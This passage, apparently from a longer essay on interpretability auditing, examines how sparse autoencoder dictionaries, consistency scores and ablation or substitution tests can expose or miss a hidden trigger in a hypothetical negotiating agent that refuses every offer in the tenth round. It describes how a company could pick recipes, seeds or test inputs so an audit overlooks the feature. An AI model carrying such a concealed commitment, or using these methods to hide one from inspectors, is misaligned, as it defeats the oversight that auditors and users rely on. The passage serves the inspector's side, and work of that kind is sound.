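Gerasimov and colleagues combined runs differently, to get one dictionary of ordinary size that depends less on the seed. They collected the feature directions from several runs and dropped any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They then filled a new dictionary with the 16,384 directions that recurred most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

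The result explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Its labels scored slightly better (0.85 against 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing features. A modest number of source runs was enough to remove most unstable features.

This method is sensible for building a general research dictionary but poor for finding a rare commitment, because a feature found in 5% of runs is among the first it discards. A company could adopt the method in good faith, or could cite its better label scores while using it to remove a feature the company wanted to hide. The inspector should ask for the rejected directions as well as the dictionary.

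Even dropping duplicates can lose the commitment. In the three-direction example, the entry for "price talk, final round" is (a + c)/√2, which has a cosine of 0.71 with both a and c. If "price talk" is already in the pool, the rule would discard the combined entry as a copy of it. If the combined entry came first, the rule would instead discard c when a later run supplied it. A higher cosine threshold would keep both but leave many more features to read.

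### How many runs, and on how many texts

If p is a feature's reappearance rate, the chance that at least one of N dictionaries contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A feature found in 5% of runs turns up in at least one of five dictionaries 23% of the time, and in at least one of a hundred 99.4% of the time. She would need 14 dictionaries for an even chance of finding it. Here she benefits from the same variation between seeds that helped the company when it chose one dictionary from a private batch. If the company trains the dictionaries, though, it must use seeds drawn in public. Otherwise it can collect a hundred dictionaries that all lack the feature.

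The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they are only in part. In their proofs, Gadgil and colleagues treat the training set as fixed, because otherwise it would make separate runs dependent on one another. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same text in the same order for every seed, since they wanted to isolate the effect of the starting values. If the text lacks the trigger, it lacks it for every seed. With g again as the chance that the text contains the trigger, and on the same assumption that no run learns the feature without it, the chance of missing the feature is

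(1 − g) + g(1 − p)^N

| Dictionaries | Chance of missing the feature if the text contains the trigger | Chance if there is a 10% risk that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 96% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 20 | 36% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 10.5% |

Adding seeds never brings the last column below 10%, but splitting the same hundred runs between two texts does. If each text has its own independent 10% risk and she trains 50 dictionaries on each, the chance of missing the feature falls to about 2.9%. With four texts and 25 dictionaries on each, it falls to about 1.5%.

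But two texts chosen by the same person probably don't have independent risks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the inspector never thinks of a tenth round, and so never includes one in any text. The risk then stays at 5% or more no matter how many texts she writes. Instead of writing a third text herself, she would do better to get texts from people who know different things about the agent, such as a former customer or someone who has negotiated against it.

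Dictionaries that share a size or encoder type also miss the same features, so a hundred small ones might all lack a feature for the tenth-round refusal. The inspector should therefore vary the text, size and type as well as the seed, since a hundred seeds of one recipe are probably not the best use of her budget.

### Reading what the runs find

Training time is easier to estimate. Gadgil and colleagues trained a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B in about 11 hours on one powerful chip, so a hundred would take about 1,100 chip-hours, which could be split across chips running in parallel. A boosted series of eight took 125 hours, and its dictionaries have to be trained in order.

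A hundred dictionaries of 16,384 features contain about 1.6 million features. In the labelling procedure that Gerasimov and colleagues used, a language model reads 15 passages to write each label and judges 14 more to score it, for a total of about 48 million passages. A company or a government institute could afford that. But a person spending five seconds on each label would need about 2,300 hours to read them all, which is more than a working year.

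Most of those features are repeats, so dropping duplicates shortens the list a lot. In the GPT-2 experiment, each run had about 1,600 unstable features. If none of them ever matched another run, a hundred runs would add 160,000 distinct features. If each one reappeared in 5% of the other runs, the total would be nearer 27,000. Reading those labels would take between about 40 and 220 hours, on top of the time for features that recur more often. The inspector could shorten the list further by reading only the features that are active in situations she finds suspicious, but she would then again depend on guessing the trigger.

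More dictionaries also produce more false alarms. Suppose again that one run in ten on an innocent network yields a feature with an alarming label. Five independent runs have a 41% chance of yielding at least one such feature, and a hundred runs are almost certain to. If she finds an alarming label among a hundred dictionaries, she learns very little until she has tested what the feature does.

### Consistency as a standard

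If every run gave the same dictionary, she would have to read it only once. Partly for this reason, Song and colleagues argue that dictionaries should be judged on consistency as well as on reconstruction and sparsity. They argue that researchers can't reproduce a finding about a feature that vanishes when someone else trains the dictionary. They also discuss developers who train on private data and share only the dictionary and its labels. Outsiders can't check that data, but a feature that appears in many runs is less likely to be an accident of one.

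The measure they propose is the average absolute cosine between paired features, so identical dictionaries score 1. On synthetic data with 16 known features, TopK dictionaries of the right size matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the older ReLU type. Dictionaries that were too large, with 160 entries for 80 features, still matched the true features well (0.95) but agreed less with one another (0.77), because there were several good ways to use the spare entries. When the dictionaries were too small, with 80 entries for 800 features, the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between dictionaries fell to 0.60.

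Feature pairs with high cosines also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of each pair's labels from 1 to 10, the pairs with the highest cosines averaged 8.3 and those with the lowest averaged 1.7. An inspector could therefore reuse one run's labels in the next with some confidence, at least for well-matched features.

The argument is weaker for a hidden commitment, because it supports trusting what a dictionary contains but offers little evidence about what is missing. An overall score also barely reflects rare features. In Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M dictionaries, only 127 of about 16,000 features were in the rarest group. If none of those 127 had a counterpart, the average would fall by only 0.004. They recommend reporting consistency by feature frequency, and an inspector should insist on it.

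### Designs that narrow the possible solutions

Ordinary training treats a dictionary and any reshuffling of it as equally good. The ordered dictionaries of Wang and colleagues remove this freedom by making the network's activations as recoverable as possible from the first entry alone, then from the first two, and so on:

L = Σ_ℓ p_ℓ ‖h − ĥ^(ℓ)‖²

Here ĥ^(ℓ) is the reconstruction from the first ℓ entries, and p_ℓ is the weight given to that length. An earlier design, the Matryoshka dictionary, does the same for only a few lengths.

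On synthetic data with 100 known features, ordering the features raised the average cosine similarity between dictionaries trained with different seeds from 0.57 to 0.66, and the match with the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. On a real network, Gemma-2-2B, the results were more mixed. With dictionaries of 4,096 features, the earliest entries were more stable than in Matryoshka dictionaries, but average stability over all entries was lower. The order roughly follows how common or useful a feature is, so the feature for a rare refusal would probably come late, where the method helps least.

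Ordering does help the inspector in one way in the three-direction example. If a and b come first, those two entries alone reconstruct a final-round activation a + c as a in dictionary 1, with a squared error of 1. Dictionary 2 codes the same activation entirely with a later entry, so its first two entries contribute nothing and the squared error is 2. The ordered loss therefore favours dictionary 1, where c has its own entry.

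Archetypal dictionaries, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for image models, limit the directions themselves. Each entry must lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning it is a weighted average of real activations. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made dictionaries more similar across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text and couldn't get competitive reconstructions, so its value for language models is uncertain.

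The archetypal rule, applied strictly, would be bad for this inspector. Every activation in the example contains one unit of a or b, so any weighted average of activations contains amounts of a and b that sum to one. The direction c contains neither, so it can never be an entry. The corners of the hull are a, b, a + c and b + c, which match the entries of dictionary 2 except in length.

The identifiable SAE of Nelson and colleagues starts from three suspected causes of instability. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, so they often spend two entries on a direction and its opposite. The new design keeps the k largest strengths by absolute value and lets them be negative. The simple encoder is also a poor tool for finding sparse codes. The remaining cause is that entries overlap too much, and the remedy is a condition on the dictionary D:

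(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This is the exact form of the first condition in Nelson and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, where a small δ means the entries are nearly perpendicular. It covers only entries active across pairs of inputs in the data, because checking every combination would take far too long. They report that both versions of their design have lower reconstruction error and better stability than standard TopK dictionaries.

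In the example, allowing negative strengths helps a chooser slightly, because it removes the obstacle to leaving a commitment of varying strength out of dictionary 2. The condition on overlap hinders the chooser. Dictionary 2 contains both a and (a + c)/√2, so its δ is at least 0.71, while dictionary 1 has a δ of zero. A recipe that enforces a small δ would rule out dictionary 2.

So of two recipes designed for repeatability, one would show the inspector the commitment every time and the other would never show it, even on the same network. If the company may choose among repeatable recipes, it regains much of the freedom it lost when repeatability was required, and it would have a published reason for whichever recipe it picked.

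### The same omission every time

A dictionary can be perfectly repeatable and still leave out the commitment. If the training text has no final rounds, the activations in the example are only a and b. Dictionary 3, which is {a, b}, then reconstructs them exactly, and its entries are perpendicular and lie in the convex hull. The ordered, archetypal and identifiable recipes could all produce it with every seed and get a perfect consistency score. The guarantee that Nelson and colleagues prove has the same limit because it covers only the training distribution.

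A high score can even come from entries that have learned very little. Wang and colleagues trained ordered dictionaries for Pythia-70M on two different collections of text, starting both from the same seed. The dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and put their entries in almost the same order. They suspect that the later entries had barely moved from their shared random starting values, which would inflate the agreement. With different seeds, dictionaries trained on different texts agreed less than dictionaries trained on the same text, by around 0.1 to 0.2. Consistency tests should therefore use different seeds, and a prescribed recipe has to specify the text too.

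The objection is right, but repeatability is still useful. An ordinary recipe may reveal a commitment in some runs and not in others, while a fully repeatable one reveals it in every run or in none. Trying more seeds therefore can't help the company hide the commitment or help the inspector find it. The inspector still benefits, because researchers can study in advance what the recipe misses. They could plant commitments in test networks and see which ones it reveals. If it revealed all of 59 planted commitments, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of commitments of that kind. They would need only one run per network, whereas an unstable recipe would need many. The result would apply to the machinery agent only if the agent's commitment resembled the planted ones, so a test on broad habits would prove little about a rule for the tenth round.

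Repeatability would also make it easier to compare dictionaries trained on different texts. At present, even runs on the same text differ in many features, so an inspector who trains on two texts can't tell which differences come from the text. With a repeatable recipe, nearly all the differences would come from the text. She could train one dictionary on nine-round negotiations and another on negotiations that continue to the tenth round, then look first at the features that appear only in the second dictionary. Existing recipes are probably not stable enough to do this for rare features, so for now she would need to train with several seeds on each text.

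## What removing a feature proves

Labels, scores and reappearance rates all describe the dictionary. A company can also offer the inspector an experiment on the network itself, which sounds like stronger evidence. Suppose the company removes a feature labelled "low bid" from the machinery agent's activations, the agent stops refusing low bids, and the company reports that it has found out why its agent refuses. The experiment may be honest, but the agent may still refuse every offer in the tenth round.

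### Three claims about a decision

Ablating a feature with direction w_i and strength z_i means running the network on h − z_i w_i instead of h. This sets the feature's strength to zero, but some researchers set it to its average over a set of inputs. Both methods usually leave the remainder, h − ĥ, unchanged.

Experiments of this kind can support three different claims:

1. This feature affects the decision. The tester removes it, and the decision changes.
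2. These features together suffice for the decision. The tester removes everything else, and the decision stays the same.
3. Nothing outside the dictionary affects the decision. The tester changes the remainder, and the decision stays the same.

The company has shown that the "low bid" feature affects how its agent responds to low bids. It could also show that 50 features suffice for every decision in the first nine rounds. Neither result is evidence about the tenth. To rule out a commitment that the dictionary omits, someone has to show that nothing outside the dictionary affects the decision in that round. If that is true, the refusal must depend on one or more features in the dictionary, whatever their labels, and the inspector can look for them by removing features in a tenth round.

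### Substitution, one situation at a time

The substitution test directly tests the effect of the remainder, because the reconstruction leaves the remainder out. The inspector has to compare the agent's decisions with and without the substitution for each kind of situation, because an average over all situations can hide a complete failure in one kind, as it did with dictionary 3 in the three-direction example.

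A changed decision doesn't prove that the agent has a hidden commitment. The reconstruction loses some information on nearly every input, and the agent may just negotiate worse without it. The inspector can compare the tenth round with earlier rounds. She can also test the remainder, which is what the reconstruction leaves out, using two matched conversations that contain the same generous offer, one in round nine and the other in round ten. She combines the features from one conversation with the remainder from the other.

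| Features from | Remainder from | If the features carry the refusal | If the remainder carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | Round 9 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Round 9 | Round 10 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Round 10 | Round 9 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Round 10 | Round 10 | Refuses | Refuses |

If the model accepts in both mixed runs, the refusal requires both the features and the remainder. If it refuses in both, either one is enough to cause the refusal, and a plain substitution test would have missed the remainder's contribution.

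The substitution also has to cover every route to the decision. A dictionary for one component's output leaves the rest of the network untouched. It is safer to make the substitution at every token in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The choice of layer still matters, because an early layer may represent only the round number, and later layers may turn "round ten" into a refusal. A dictionary for that early layer would pass the test without being rigged, even though it contains no feature for refusing, so she should test several layers.

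A company could also train a dictionary to pass the substitution test, which is in effect how Braun and colleagues trained their behaviour-trained dictionaries. One of these used 27.5 active features per token on average, while an ordinary dictionary that raised the prediction loss by nearly the same amount used 69.4. Because behaviour-trained dictionaries can change the activations in later layers, the inspector should compare those activations as well as the decisions.

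### An experiment that kept track of the remainder

Researchers often ignore the remainder when they ablate features, but in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated it as a part of the network they could remove like any feature. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer of Pythia-70M. The remainders accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

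The decision they studied was grammatical. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". They measured the preference as

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

A feature's effect is the change in m when the model runs on "The teacher" with that feature set to the value it has on "The teachers". Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive m is to a small change in each feature. They kept the features and remainders whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, and called this set C a circuit.

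They then tested whether the circuit suffices. They set everything outside C to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. Fewer than 100 features and remainders explained most of the performance on sentences that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. With neurons in place of features, it took about 1,500 to explain half.

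When they next removed all the remainders, performance fell severely, and adding more features could not restore it. The damage came mainly from removing the residual stream's remainders, and removing those of the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. They then kept every remainder and removed just a few features from the circuit, which eliminated the model's performance on the task. So the model needed both the features and the remainders to do the task properly.

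This was hard to predict from the ordinary scores, since the residual-stream dictionaries recovered between 92% and 97% of the loss when inserted one at a time. But they failed by the standard an inspector needs, because something outside them clearly affected the decision. It may have been only many small inaccuracies adding up across layers. Marks and colleagues did not investigate what the remainders contained, and a company with the same result could truthfully say that its dictionaries were of normal published quality.

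The smaller circuits are also less complete than they look. To get one that people could label by hand, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 features and remainders were left. These had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means they account for about a fifth of the model's performance, even though their labels describe a plausible mechanism in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the words in between.

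All these figures are averages over a set of sentences, which is their main weakness for detecting a rare commitment. If a feature changes m by 5 on one input in 1,000 and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 0.005. That is far below the threshold of 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used for several of their circuits, so the feature would not appear in the circuit.

### Many explanations that pass

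*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a strict enough causal test leaves only one possible explanation, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first looked for parts of the network that could compute its whole truth table alone, and found 85 that made no errors. For each part, they then counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations, and found 536 on average. That makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

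They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They counted a match as perfect if swapping internal values between inputs always had the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both matched perfectly, in 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that reproduced the output.

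None of these explanations was a feature dictionary. Méloux and colleagues note that the problem might not carry over to language models, although they think anyone who believes this should have to show it. They also ask whether the problem matters, since an explanation that predicts what the network does and how to change it may not need to be the only one.

That reply works for XOR, where the two inputs have only four combinations and every surviving explanation predicts all four outputs correctly. It works less well for an agent whose possible conversations nobody can list. Two explanations may give the same predictions for every negotiation anyone has tried but different predictions for the tenth round, and the company can present whichever it likes. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, which for a dictionary amounts to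 testing the remainder.

### Effects that the intervention creates

Removing a feature can also change a decision that the feature plays no part in. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Take two perpendicular directions of length one. Direction u differs between two inputs, but nothing later in the network reads it. Direction v can change the output, but has the same value on both inputs. Now combine them:

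w = (u + v) / √2

Suppose the activation's component along u is 2 on input A and 0 on input B. A tester runs the network on B but copies in A's value along w. The two values along w differ by 2/√2, so the tester adds

(2/√2) × w = u + v

to the activation. The added u does nothing. The added v can change the output, although v never distinguished the two inputs. It looks as though w carried the information, when the intervention itself put the network in a state that neither input produces.

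Removing the component along w has a similar effect. On input A, it subtracts u + v, which pushes the network backwards along v.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language task, where the model must identify which person named in a sentence is the recipient. A direction in one MLP block seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributed almost nothing. They found the direction by searching for the one that changed the output most when patched. They argue that such directions probably exist in most MLP blocks between two communicating parts of a network, and that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

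Not everyone regards this as an illusion. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others replied that a direction found this way still lets people predict and control the model's behaviour, which may be all they want. But an inspector needs to know why the agent refuses when nobody is interfering with it.

A company could use such a direction as a decoy. It might search for one whose removal stops some refusals, find that it is most active on low bids, and present it as the reason the agent refuses. An inspector with the weights can test that explanation by separating the part of the direction that affects later layers from the part that doesn't. If the part that affects them doesn't vary between accepted and refused offers in normal use, the direction is a poor explanation of the refusals.

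*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related warning from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops them singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary loss of song. The sudden silencing seems to disrupt other circuits needed for song, and removing a feature is sudden in the same way.

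### Removals that seem to do nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature has no role because removing it left the decision unchanged. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others, which found backup components in language models. These components are normally dormant and become active when another component is removed. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rushing and Nanda, which found that later components partly make up for a removed attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input.

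So the company could remove the feature "last round of a negotiation", show that the agent still refuses, and conclude that the feature is harmless. But the agent may recognise the last round another way, such as by counting the messages.

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice involving a region, found on both sides of the brain, whose activity prepares the animal for a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, it did not recover in time. An inspector can likewise remove several features together. With 64 features active at a token, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, which a computer can test for a single decision, though not for every token of every conversation. It may be quicker to remove half the active features at a time and check whether the model still refuses.

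If the network still refuses after every feature is removed at every token of a layer, the remainder is probably carrying the refusal. But removing that much puts the network in an unnatural state, which might itself cause a refusal. The swap between rounds nine and ten changes less and is easier to interpret.

### What a feature's score predicts

Testers cannot remove every combination of thousands of features, so they usually start with those whose activity most closely follows the behaviour in question. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this match is a poor guide to what removing a feature will do.

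Their example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which a Gemma model completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A standard scoring method picked out 39 relevant features. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though removing the top one changed the activations four times as much. They chose this example afterwards to make the point, but the general results agree with it. Across four model-dictionary pairs, predictions based on gradients were right about the direction of the effect of removing a feature in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, fitted to how the output varied with a feature's activity, were right in 17% to 35%. That is worse than guessing, probably in part because the probe read only the last token and predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

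They also prove that no score based only on observation can settle the matter in general. Let F be the function that turns activations into an output, and let x₁ be one of the observed activations. Choose a direction ζ perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and define

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so F and G give the same outputs and the same scores. But if the activation changes by r, the two outputs differ by ζ · r, which can have any size and either sign. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable test prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences between them spanned at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those dimensions.

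If none of the observed prompts is a tenth round, the refusal direction may well be one like ζ. Each feature would then have the same score in a network that refuses along that direction as in one that doesn't.

Gradients help because they come from the actual network, which rules out the imaginary alternative G. But they measure only the effect of small changes. If the agent refuses once the signal passes a threshold, and not before, the gradient on an ordinary input may be zero.

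### When the company supplies the tests

The company that chooses the dictionary may also choose the experiments used to support it. If so, it decides which inputs to use, which features to remove, what to replace them with and how to report the results.

Another experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how much the inputs matter. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. On biographies like these, a classifier that uses gender gives the same answers as one that uses profession. The difference appeared on a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in each job.

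| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Retrained after the removal | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A company that tested only on male professors and female nurses could have reported excellent results for the original.

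The second row is encouraging for an inspector, because Marks and colleagues did not use the balanced set to choose which features to remove. They found 67 features that affected the classifier's answers on the lopsided set, read the text that activated each one and the words it promoted, and removed the 55 that had to do with gender. Using the dictionary, they found a dependence that they could not have found from the test inputs alone. But those biographies contained gendered words, so the relevant features were active, and the researchers had trained the dictionaries themselves, with no wish to hide anything.

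The choice of features to remove can look just as reasonable. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, developed a statistical test to find features genuinely associated with positive or negative film reviews. The method needs fewer features than examples, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 and acknowledged that this might miss rare but important ones. A company could use the same rule to decide which features to remove. It would almost certainly exclude a feature for a refusal that comes up on ten tokens per million.

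When a feature is removed by replacing it with its average, the company can choose which inputs to average over. Suppose the refusal feature has strength 1 in every tenth round and 0 otherwise. If the company averages over only the tenth rounds, it replaces 1 with 1 in those rounds. It could then report truthfully that it ablated the feature in 500 tenth rounds without changing any decision. The inspector should ask which inputs went into the average, and also ask for a test that sets the feature to zero.

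### Inputs chosen by the inspector

Most of these tricks fail if the inspector chooses the inputs. She can run the agent on a large batch of negotiations, with and without the substitution, and look at every decision that differs. She doesn't have to train a dictionary or even read the labels to do this. If the agent refuses in the tenth round of even one negotiation and its substituted version accepts, that shows the dictionary leaves out something that matters.

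This is a considerable advantage over watching the agent alone. Sellers often refuse offers, so a refusal in the tenth round may not seem odd to her. A difference between the two runs stands out even if she doesn't know what to suspect. She can then repeat that conversation with higher offers to see whether any price changes the answer. If the two runs agree, she can remove the active features in groups and check whether any refusal becomes an acceptance, in case a feature with a harmless label encodes the commitment.

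She does need someone other than the company to run the network on her inputs with the dictionary in place.

Passing any number of tests can't prove that the dictionary is complete, although a single failure can show that it isn't. If the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 inputs that an inspector draws, 3,000 inputs give her a 95% chance of including it at least once. If she draws them from company records that stop after round nine, before the trigger appears, her chance is zero however many she draws. A feature that represents the refusal then has strength zero on every input, so removing it changes no activations. The remainder contains no trace of the refusal either, and the dictionary passes the substitution test.

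Without the trigger, she could push the activations in many directions and watch for refusals. She would find some, since Arditi and colleagues made ordinary chat models refuse harmless requests by adding one direction. But this would show only that the agent can refuse, as any seller must be able to. To learn that it refuses every offer in round ten, she needs at least one input that reaches round ten.
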